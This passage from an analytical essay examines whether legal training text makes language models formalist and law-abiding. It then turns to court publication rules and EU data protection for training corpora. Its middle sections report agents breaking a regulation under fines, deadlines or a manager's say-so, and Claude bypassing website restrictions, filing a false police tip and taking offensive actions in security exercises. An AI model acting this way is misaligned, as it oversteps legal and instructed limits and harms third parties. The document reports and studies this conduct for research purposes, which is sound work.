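These results show fidelity to legal materials, which is not quite the same as reading them literally. Reading South Dakota's standard literally gives no answer, so GPT-5 had to work one out from precedents. A more direct test of literalism would use a rule whose wording and purpose clearly conflict. In a study reviewed in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026), Engel and McAdams asked GPT whether objects such as bicycles and skateboards count as vehicles under a rule against vehicles in a park. Its answers resembled those of human respondents.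 But the question was about the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", and a model could answer it well and still bar an ambulance from the park in an emergency.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched every expected answer on the accident case, while GPT-4o matched 90 per cent, Llama 4 Maverick 75 per cent, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong because it always chose the state where both parties lived. It would have looked like a perfect formalist if tested only on the South Dakota cases. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on a great deal of American law, so the differences between them are more likely to come from later training or general ability than from the amount of legal text.

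### Is formalism an effect of legal text?

The experiment in *Judge AI* offers a possible link to training text. Spamann and Klöhn had asked 31 federal judges and 91 law students to decide an appeal against a war crimes conviction, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the conviction. Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to GPT-4o. When the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, the students about 91 per cent of the time, and the judges 40 per cent of the time.

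Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o had absorbed from its training text the "official story" found in judgments and textbooks, that judges follow the law and do not make it. In the experiment, the judges' decisions varied with the defendant's character, but none of them mentioned sympathy in their explanations. A model trained on opinions learns only from the reasons judges state, so it could absorb the official story even if other reasons affected the decisions. The students' behaviour fits this account, since they too had learned law mostly from written materials.

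The explanation remains a guess. Posner and Saran also consider that developers may have trained models to respect the rule of law, and their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. GPT-4o was also not a very strict formalist. When precedent pointed towards overturning the conviction, the model still upheld it in about three-quarters of its runs.

That habit may come from legal text, because most real appeals fail. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, and it answered 17 or 18 in every version, whatever the precedent. Posner and Saran suspect it was relying on how appeals usually end. If so, training on case law could make a model side with the earlier decision-maker because appeal courts usually do, which would look like deference even though it didn't come from respect for authority.

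GPT-4o could describe other ways of judging but did not adopt them. Posner and Saran gave it *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide whether trapped cavers who ate a companion are guilty of murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would overturn the war crimes conviction. But when the researchers told it to decide the appeal using each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. When they told it to be a realist, it gave policy reasons for upholding the conviction.

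### Agents under pressure

A model gains nothing from either answer when it decides a case, but Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested 12 models in a position where breaking a rule would help their employer. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a toner cartridge supplier. Its instructions included an environmental regulation that required a supplier certificate for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

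The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and what the assistant was told about fines. The "small fine" in the table is $2,400 and an audit is unlikely, so breaking the rule would save money on average. The figures are the percentage of choices that went to a certified supplier, for six of the models.

| Model | "Requires", no fine mentioned | "Requires", small fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned |
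|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

Mentioning a small fine made Gemini 3 Flash break a rule it had otherwise kept every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. Legal text contains many rules with penalties, and company filings routinely describe fines as a business risk. Training on such text might encourage models to treat fines as prices too, but this experiment did not test that, because it put the fine in the prompt rather than in the training data.

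The tests of authority used the neutral wording. When the prompt included a manager's permission to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine level. A board policy of cutting costs reduced compliance even more, leaving five models at between 0 and 4 per cent at every fine level. Neither a manager nor a board can waive a state regulation, so law-following AI should avoid this kind of deference.

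A deadline, however, was more effective pressure than rank. When the fine was small, GPT-OSS-120B still complied with the law 67 per cent of the time if an employee bluntly claimed the right to decide, but only 9 per cent if the employee cited a deadline. No model exceeded 9 per cent under the deadline. When the researchers added an instruction to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked, Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered fully, while DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.7 and Gemma 4 stayed at zero.

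Overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent, but these totals exaggerate lawbreaking. A third of the conditions described the regulation as "not mandatory", so choosing a cheap supplier in them broke no rule. The neutral wording also states a duty less strongly than "requires". The results under "requires" are the best evidence of lawbreaking, and there most models complied even when the prompt mentioned a small fine.

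The developers' accounts of their post-training did not predict which models would comply. Okamoto and colleagues could not examine the effect of pretraining text. Other researchers have found similar behaviour with other laws. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents tend to put the task before legal limits. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) warns that tests which check only the final output miss some violations, such as an agent's failure to ask for consent.

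### Knowing a rule and keeping it

Few of these violations came from ignorance of the rule. Okamoto and colleagues examined 6,743 of them and found that the assistant mentioned the regulation in 96 per cent. Usually it acknowledged the rule and then recommended the cheap supplier anyway. Many assistants that had broken the rule switched to a certified supplier when an employee simply asked them to double-check.

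Reports from Anthropic show the same gap outside simulations. In October 2026, the company disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use, and that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Some restrictions protected data available only for a fee. Such a restriction is hard to miss because the agent has to find a way past it, but the agent may treat it as a technical obstacle rather than a rule.

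Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports a different kind of failure, which occurred while Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the police tip form and wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions banned logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

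The model could therefore claim to have followed most of the wording of its instructions while defeating their obvious purpose, which was to avoid affecting the real world. A person who sent such a tip could also be prosecuted under a law that Claude's instructions did not mention. To obey the law, an agent has to recall the relevant rule unprompted, whereas Okamoto and colleagues' assistants had the regulation available.

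In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had carried out real attacks during cybersecurity exercises. Its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but still took offensive actions. Its instructions for the exercise were to attack, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

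More legal text would mainly add to the rules these models can already state. It would improve their conduct only if it changed what they do after recognising a rule, and there is little reason to expect that from statutes alone. Judicial opinions are more promising, but a judge applying a rule has no competing task to finish, as a purchasing assistant does.

### An experiment that would isolate legal text

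Models trained specially for law already exist. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran describe one that Fei and colleagues trained on more than a million legal texts, and which beat GPT-4 at classifying and analysing legal material. Such results measure skill. To measure the three behaviours, a researcher could take one base model and give separate copies the same amount of continued pretraining on different text:

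- statutes and regulations;
- judicial opinions;
- lawyers' briefs;
- scholarly articles outside law, which are formal but contain few legal norms;
- ordinary web text.

The small supply of statutes limits the size of the experiment. The codes and regulations in Pile of Law come to about 10 gigabytes, or roughly 2.5 billion tokens. Each copy of the model could train on a billion tokens without repeating any text, and the same amount of company filings was enough to make two small models less toxic. The researcher should train several copies on each kind of text from different random starting points, and check that none has lost general ability.

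A test of deference would present the same request from people of different rank, some with power over the matter and some without. A model that respects legitimate authority should consider whether the person has that power and ignore their rank. A test of literalness would use rules with an obvious purpose and include cases where the wording and the purpose give different answers. For example, a ban on vehicles meant to keep a park quiet covers an ambulance, which it was never meant to exclude, but may not cover a noisy drone. Many of the rules should come from schools, households and games, to check that the model can reason about purposes generally and hasn't just learned the style of court documents.

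The test of whether a model obeys the law could adapt the purchasing task, using only mandatory wording. Some prompts should state the law, and others should require the agent to recall it. Some tasks also need a cheap, lawful solution, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. The researcher should examine each task's full record to catch omissions.

A base model may not follow instructions, so the first round would compare the probabilities it gives to two written endings, one that keeps the rule and one that breaks it. Every copy would then receive identical post-training and attempt the full tasks. This stage would be worth running twice, once with ordinary instruction training and once with safety training added, because an effect that remains after instruction training may disappear when safety training is added.

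The experiment needs many more trials than most of those described here. Okamoto and colleagues ran each condition 25 times, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50 per cent. To detect a difference *d* between two rates near *p*, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of success, each group needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

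trials. For a 5-point difference near 50 per cent, that is about 1,570. The trials should cover many different scenarios, because repeating one scenario mostly measures how a model responds to that scenario.

O'Keefe's expectation would have real support if court opinions improved models' compliance with the law more than both the scholarly articles and the web text did, and if the gain survived post-training in tasks unrelated to courts. If the scholarly articles worked as well as the opinions, the cause would be formal prose. Briefs would deserve the closest attention if copies of the model trained on them broke more rules while giving better legal reasons, because a human supervisor who read those reasons might approve the violation.

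## Can courts' publication rules guide the choice of training data?

Courts' publication rules are a good guide to what developers should remove from training data, but they don't reliably show what is safe to keep. A language model rarely needs a detail that courts withhold despite the public's interest in open justice. But details that courts publish, such as an adult defendant's name, may still harm the people they concern once a model has learned them.

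### The case for a legal minimum

In 2022, when Henderson and colleagues argued for basing filters on legal rules, developers had no shared standard for filtering. The researchers compared the filters behind five well-known sets of training text: CCNet, C4, the Pile, and the data for GPT-3 and Gopher. None of the five teams had an explicit filter for sensitive personal information. For toxic text, C4's developers used a list of banned words, Gopher's used Google SafeSearch, the Pile's left out some sources, and the other two teams had no filter.

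Filtering too much also has drawbacks. Henderson and colleagues give the example of the US Census Bureau, which protected people's privacy by adding random noise to statistics. This led to errors in redrawing congressional districts. Courts and legislatures have long debated the same trade-off in public, so developers can start from their answers.

Henderson and colleagues think it is almost always right, in any country, to remove children's names, birth dates, and account and identity numbers. They suggest the American court rules as a minimum because, of the systems they studied, the American one favours openness the most, so a developer has little reason to include what even American courts withhold. The courts' rules often cover facts that are already public elsewhere, so the researchers think developers may need to apply similar rules to ordinary web pages.

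The minimum set by court rules needs some adjustment outside court records. The rules on birth dates and children's names were meant for lawsuits, and a developer who applied them to every web page would delete Abraham Lincoln's birthday and Anne Frank's name. The team behind GPT-NL, the Dutch government-funded model, used a simple test to separate public figures from private people. When van Oort and colleagues turned the database Wikidata into Dutch sentences, they left out everyone without a Wikipedia page. The test is rough because a person with a page may still have private facts, but a computer can apply it to millions of people.

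No one appears to have published an experiment that trained a model on web text filtered by courts' publication rules and measured how much personal information the model reveals. The case for using those rules as a minimum standard therefore depends on the quality of the rules, not on evidence that they make models safer.

### Courts publish for a different purpose

Courts publish judgments so that people can see how judges use their power. Developers want the same text to make a model more capable, and a person who accepts publication for public scrutiny may object to its use in training.

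Henderson and colleagues reply that people in American federal lawsuits give implied consent, because they have ample notice that their names and the details of their cases will become public. But someone sued in 1995 could have expected a neighbour to read the file, not a company to train a chatbot on it. Witnesses, patients and children may never have chosen to be in a lawsuit.

Developers may not share courts' reasons for publishing, but this is a much stronger objection to using the rules as permission than to using them as a minimum for what to withhold. If a court withholds a child's name despite having an important reason to publish, a developer with a weaker reason to include the name should withhold it too. But when a court publishes a defendant's name for open justice, a developer can't rely on that reason unless the model serves a similar purpose, such as legal research.

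One exception is evidence that a judge keeps secret until a trial ends so that jurors don't learn about it. A developer who collects the record years later has no need to leave it out.

### Details that identify people in combination

Judges usually decide what to withhold one case at a time, but a corpus puts each case alongside millions of other documents. The German Commons, for example, contains both anonymised judgments and newspapers. Gienapp and colleagues took many of the newspapers from a collection that runs from 1671 to 1994. Most are probably too old to mention anyone still alive, but a report from the later decades could name a defendant whom the court had anonymised.

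Henderson and colleagues accept that readers might identify some protected litigants, but argue that these people have the protection the law entitles them to and had a chance to ask the court for more. This is a reasonable defence of republishing a judgment, but it doesn't show that the judgment is safe to include in a training corpus that the court never considered.

The better approach is to treat the courts' publication rules as a minimum and also test the whole corpus. A developer could take a sample of anonymised judgments, search the other documents for the same unusual facts, and count how often they reveal a person's name. When they do, the developer could mask the name in the other document or drop the judgment.

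European regulators have also moved away from assessing a document in isolation. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, explains that under guidelines from July 2026, whether data is anonymous may depend on which organisation holds it. The same judgment could therefore be anonymous for a reader who has only the judgment, but personal data for a developer who also holds the newspaper report.

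### Conflicting and unjust rules

Legal systems agree on minimum publication rules but disagree about much else, especially whether to publish adults' names. Henderson and colleagues left each document as its court or agency had published it, and suggest that developers could instead apply one jurisdiction's rules to every document. If documents are left as published, whether a model learns who owed a debt depends on where the creditor sued. But a developer who applied German rules to all of them would remove the names that American lawyers use to cite cases.

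Choosing between jurisdictions' rules is a value judgement, and Henderson and colleagues advise developers to start from the jurisdiction whose priorities match their own. Applying no rule is also a choice, though a less visible one. A company may pick the most lenient country's rules because they remove the least text. It could reduce this risk by choosing the rules before it knows how much text they would remove, and by giving weight to the law where the people in the documents live.

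The law can also be slow to change. The American courts' proposed switch from children's initials to pseudonyms is at least two years away. A developer can make the change in its training data now, because the courts' rules set only a minimum.

Injustice in the law is a more serious problem. Courts protect people unevenly, partly because litigants who can't afford a lawyer are probably less likely to persuade a judge to allow a pseudonym. Secrecy can also protect the wrong party. Henderson and colleagues cite reporting that sealed court records make it harder for regulators to protect the public.

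Developers can avoid some of this by copying the courts' general rules rather than their individual decisions. For example, a developer can mask the names of everyone who alleges sexual assault, including those who never asked a court for a pseudonym. A classifier trained on past decisions would do worse, since it would learn to protect the kinds of people judges have protected before.

### One judgment under three sets of rules

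Suppose an American federal appeals court upholds Daniel Marku's conviction for assault. The judgment gives his full name and refers to his young nephew, who saw the attack, as "J.D." It also quotes a hospital record of Marku's treatment for depression, because he argued that his illness should reduce his sentence. The table shows what a curator, the person choosing the training data, could do with each detail. In the last column, Marku is instead appealing a denial of asylum, and the hospital record describes injuries from torture.

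| Detail | US criminal appeal | German practice | US immigration appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marku's name | Keep | Mask | Mask |
| The child's initials | Mask with a neutral pseudonym | Mask with a neutral pseudonym | Mask with a neutral pseudonym |
| The medical record | Keep the diagnosis, mask the hospital and dates | Keep the diagnosis, mask the hospital and dates | Drop the quotation, keep the Board's finding |

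Under American criminal practice, the curator keeps Marku's name, which is public and which later judges may use to cite the case. The court's rule would allow the child's initials, but anyone who knows the Marku family could work out who "J.D." is, so the curator does more than the rule requires and writes "Child 1". The curator keeps the diagnosis because the judges needed it to decide the sentence and a reader needs it to follow their reasoning. The hospital's name adds nothing to that reasoning, so the curator masks it.

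A German court would have removed Marku's name before publication. German lawyers cite judgments by court, date and file number, so they lose little when the name is missing. Applying the German rule to an American judgment is harder, because the curator has to mask the title and docket number as well as the text. Anyone could use the docket number to find the original with Marku's name. The medical record is less of a problem once nobody can tell whose it is.

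The people who tortured Marku, the asylum seeker in the appeal, might be looking for him. The Board of Immigration Appeals doesn't always replace names with initials, so the curator can't assume that it has hidden his. Exact injuries, dates and places could also identify him to his torturers. It is safer to drop the quoted record and keep the Board's conclusion that his injuries support his account.

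If the corpus includes both a man's asylum appeal and his criminal appeal, masking his name in the asylum decision may not be enough to hide his identity, because the criminal judgment could mention his country, his nephew and his hospital treatment next to his full name. In that case, the curator should mask his name in both or drop the asylum decision.

The right choice for the criminal appeal depends on what the model is for. A legal research tool needs the names of cases. A general assistant has little use for Marku's name, so the German practice is a better default there, at least for people who aren't public figures.

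### Why an open licence does not settle privacy

A copyright licence is permission from the owner of a text's copyright. Marku and his nephew own no rights in the judgment about Marku, so nobody needs their agreement to release it. A federal judge's opinion has no copyright to license. A developer can therefore establish that the text is free to copy without learning whether the people in it would accept its use.

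According to Gienapp and colleagues, German court decisions are exempt from copyright, and the collections of them used in the German Commons are available under CC0, a tool for giving up one's rights in a work. The people who compiled these collections can't use it to give up a litigant's right to data protection.

European regulators have recently made the same point about public data in general. Barnea Jaffa Lande's *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines on Web Scraping for Generative AI Training* explains that a company can't reuse personal data for training just because it appears on a public web page. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* warns developers not to expect regulators to exempt such data from the law.

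Conversely, a publisher's headnote may contain no personal information and still be under copyright. Developers therefore need to check each document for both privacy and copyright restrictions.

### Terms set by court publishers

A website that hosts judgments may add its own conditions. BAILII, for example, forbids users to store judgments, so a developer who respects its terms has to find British and Irish judgments elsewhere, as Henderson and colleagues encourage others to do.

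Other terms concern accuracy. The British Columbia courts ask for accurate, current copies, but anyone who masks personal details produces a copy that no longer exactly matches what the court published. Labelling the copy as altered and recording the date of the original would meet at least part of the concern.

When the UK's National Archives began to publish judgments in 2022, its Open Justice Licence allowed people to reuse them for many purposes but required separate permission to analyse them in bulk by computer. Unlike the American rules on redaction, this distinguishes between reading a judgment and processing thousands of them. A publisher that approves bulk users individually also knows whom to contact when a court withdraws a judgment.

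Working directly with the organisations that hold the text can avoid some of these problems. Van Oort and colleagues collected most of their new Dutch text this way. The judiciary was one of the organisations they worked with, and the corpus includes more than 750,000 of its rulings from this century.

### What European data protection law adds

The GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, requires organisations to have a legal basis for using personal data. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The draft covers only private organisations, including those that collect training data from websites such as public registers and those that reuse a dataset somebody else has scraped. The EDPB took comments on it until 30 October.

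Companies usually rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis. To do so, a company has to meet three conditions, which Marku's criminal appeal can illustrate:

- It needs a legitimate interest, such as building a tool that explains sentencing.
- It needs the personal data for that purpose. If the tool would work as well without Marku's name, using the name is hard to justify.
- Marku's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. His conviction and illness weigh heavily here, but masking his name would reduce the harm to him.

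The EDPB suggests several ways to reduce harm, including filtering data, using pseudonyms and avoiding websites that regularly contain certain kinds of data. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* adds that companies are much more likely to satisfy the last condition if they also publish lists of their sources, let people opt out and limit memorisation. Applying the courts' minimum would therefore help a company's case but not be enough to prove it.

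The rules on health data are stricter. The GDPR prohibits its use unless a specific exemption applies. The EDPB thinks that a ruling about search engines, *GC and Others*, may be relevant when a developer picks up such data by accident. Malcolm Dowden, a data protection lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says the activity would have to resemble a search engine's in relevant ways, and the sensitive data would have to be incidental and unintentionally collected. He says it must also be difficult or impossible to assess how much sensitive data the company is processing.

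A depression diagnosis in one criminal appeal among millions of web pages might meet these conditions, but a collection of disability appeals almost certainly would not, since anyone who downloads it knows that it consists largely of medical evidence. Article 10 of the GDPR separately restricts the use of data about criminal convictions, generally requiring official control or specific legal authorisation. A European company would therefore find it difficult to use large parts of Pile of Law without further masking.

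In 2022, Henderson and colleagues argued that government sources had presumably already complied with their own privacy rules, and that the GDPR applied only to people monitoring individuals in the EU. But the law also covers organisations based in the EU and those that offer goods or services to people there. And a court's good reason for publishing a judgment doesn't automatically justify training a model on it.

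Some critics think the EDPB's draft is too generous. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects to the comparison with search engines, because a search engine can remove a result about one person on request, while a developer can't reliably remove one person's data from a trained model. It also argues, in a passage reprinted by the National Law Review, that output filters hide the data but leave it in the model. If this is right, developers have even more reason to mask personal details before training, when they can still remove them completely.

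The law may soon change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, agreed its position on amending the GDPR. A new article would expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interest for training (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many already do so, but lawyers dispute whether current law allows it. People would keep their right to object (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and it must then agree with the Council before the amendment becomes law.

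The European Commission had proposed taking pseudonymised data out of the GDPR, an exemption that might have covered many judgments that use initials instead of names. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council prefers to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonyms. The privacy group noyb still strongly opposes the Council's plan, which its *AI* (2026) describes as "creating massive loopholes for AI".

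### The AI Act's training summary

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the training content before putting the model on the European market. A group that only releases a corpus doesn't have this duty. The Act's 2026 amendments took effect in July. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes them as simplification measures that keep the law's main provisions, and Cornelißen reports that they postponed some deadlines.

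A recent example is Apertus 1.5, part of a family of open Swiss models, which was released in July 2026 and trained on about 17 trillion tokens. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists two legal sources in its training data, a collection of Swiss case law and Multi-Legal-Pile, which combines statutes, judgments, contracts and regulations from several countries. The developers report that they removed personal information with the same filter they used for the first version.

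Someone who went to court in Switzerland can learn from this summary that Swiss judgments were in the training data, but not whether the one in her case was included. The Apertus team also publishes its datasets, so she could look for it there. If a company published a similar summary but kept its corpus secret, she could not check.

Data protection law may require more detail. Companies don't have to notify every person in their data if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* explains that under the EDPB's draft, they would then have to publish detailed privacy information, including as full a list of sources as possible.

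### What three European projects removed

GPT-NL, the German Commons and Apertus all filter personal information automatically, but the published accounts of the last two show that their filters cover little.

| Project | Official text | Details replaced | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | Dutch rulings, council papers and parliamentary documents | Personally identifiable information | The team checked 100 documents by hand |
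| German Commons | German judgments and parliamentary records | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, web addresses, card numbers and bank account numbers | Names and birth dates are not on the list |
| Apertus | Swiss and other legal text in version 1.5 | Email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers | Names and birth dates are not on the list |

The German and Swiss filters cover only one item on the American courts' list, account numbers. Courts may already have removed the other details from judgments, but nobody has removed them from ordinary web pages or old newspapers, so applying the court rules to those sources would add protection.

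Van Oort and colleagues found no missed personal information in their 100 documents, though the software had replaced some details that weren't personal. A sample this small could fail to reveal a low error rate. If 3 per cent of documents contained a missed detail, a random sample of 100 would have about a 5 per cent chance of including no such documents. An error rate of 3 per cent would affect more than 22,000 of the 750,000 court rulings.

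Gienapp and colleagues report that the final filters for licences and personal information removed only 0.08 per cent of their text. They acknowledge that such filtering offers limited protection, but expect less harm because much of the corpus is old or comes from public records. The personal information filter didn't look for most private facts, so the low figure isn't evidence that the text contains few of them. Their argument about public records is also stronger for a parliamentary speech than for a criminal judgment.

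Public descriptions of a project can make its filter sound broader than it is. EPFL's public description of Apertus says the team removed personal data before training. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), shows that the filter searched for only three types of personal data. The team didn't apply it to mathematics and code, where too many ordinary numbers look like personal data. Legal text could cause similar errors, because a simple pattern for IP addresses also matches a section number such as 12.3.1.4.

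The Apertus team also made the model less likely to memorise long passages by leaving about one token in 50 out of the training loss, so the model was not directly trained to predict those tokens. This makes it harder for the model to recite a whole page, but it still trains on the other 98 per cent of tokens. A name or a diagnosis takes only a few tokens, so the method protects these much less.

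### What developers can borrow

The fixed minimums are the easiest part of legal practice to borrow. A developer can mask identity numbers, account numbers and private people's birth dates across the whole corpus, and try hard to find children's names. Programs will miss some of these names but will find many from clues such as an age or a school.

Courts also give reasons when they depart from their usual rule, and developers could do the same. American courts start from openness, but people named in a training corpus cannot ask for a pseudonym as litigants can, so it makes more sense to mask private people's names by default and require a reason to keep one. Good reasons include that the person was acting as a public official, that the name identifies a precedent, or that the events are historically important. Henderson and colleagues usefully distinguish identifying information from sensitive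 information. For example, a lawyer's name and office number on a brief identify her but are not sensitive.

The developer could record each reason alongside the document so that others can check it. Van Oort and colleagues do something similar for whole collections by publishing each one's risk level with the data. They also explain that they kept some archives with harmful content because those archives are valuable for Dutch history.

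Courts seal, correct and withdraw records after publication, and developers should update their training corpora to match. The Apertus team has shown that later restrictions can be applied to older data on a large scale. It collected the instructions for AI crawlers that about two million of the largest websites had in place in January 2025, where available, and applied them to pages collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the multilingual ones. A developer could likewise compare every judgment with the court's current version before each training run. The EDPB already recommends recording when data was collected, which would make the comparison easier.

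However, the Apertus method gives control to a website's owner, and a person mentioned in a judgment doesn't own the court's website. That person needs a way to request removal directly. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Apertus 70B 2509* invites such requests and promises a filter that users can apply to the model's output, but states that "Currently no output filter is provided." Under the usage policy, quoted in a thread titled *Apertus* on the Open Source Initiative's forum, the institute will regularly publish a file reflecting deletion requests. Users can apply the file themselves and are responsible for the personal data they process. The person who made the request therefore depends on every user to download and apply the file.

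Under a better process, the developer would mask the record in the corpus as soon as a plausible request arrived, and someone who had not chosen the data would make the final decision and explain it. That person should also consider the public's interest, which a judge would normally weigh but nobody represents when a developer receives a private email. They should usually grant a request from a former tenant who lost one case years ago and refuse one from a mayor who wants a corruption conviction removed before an election.
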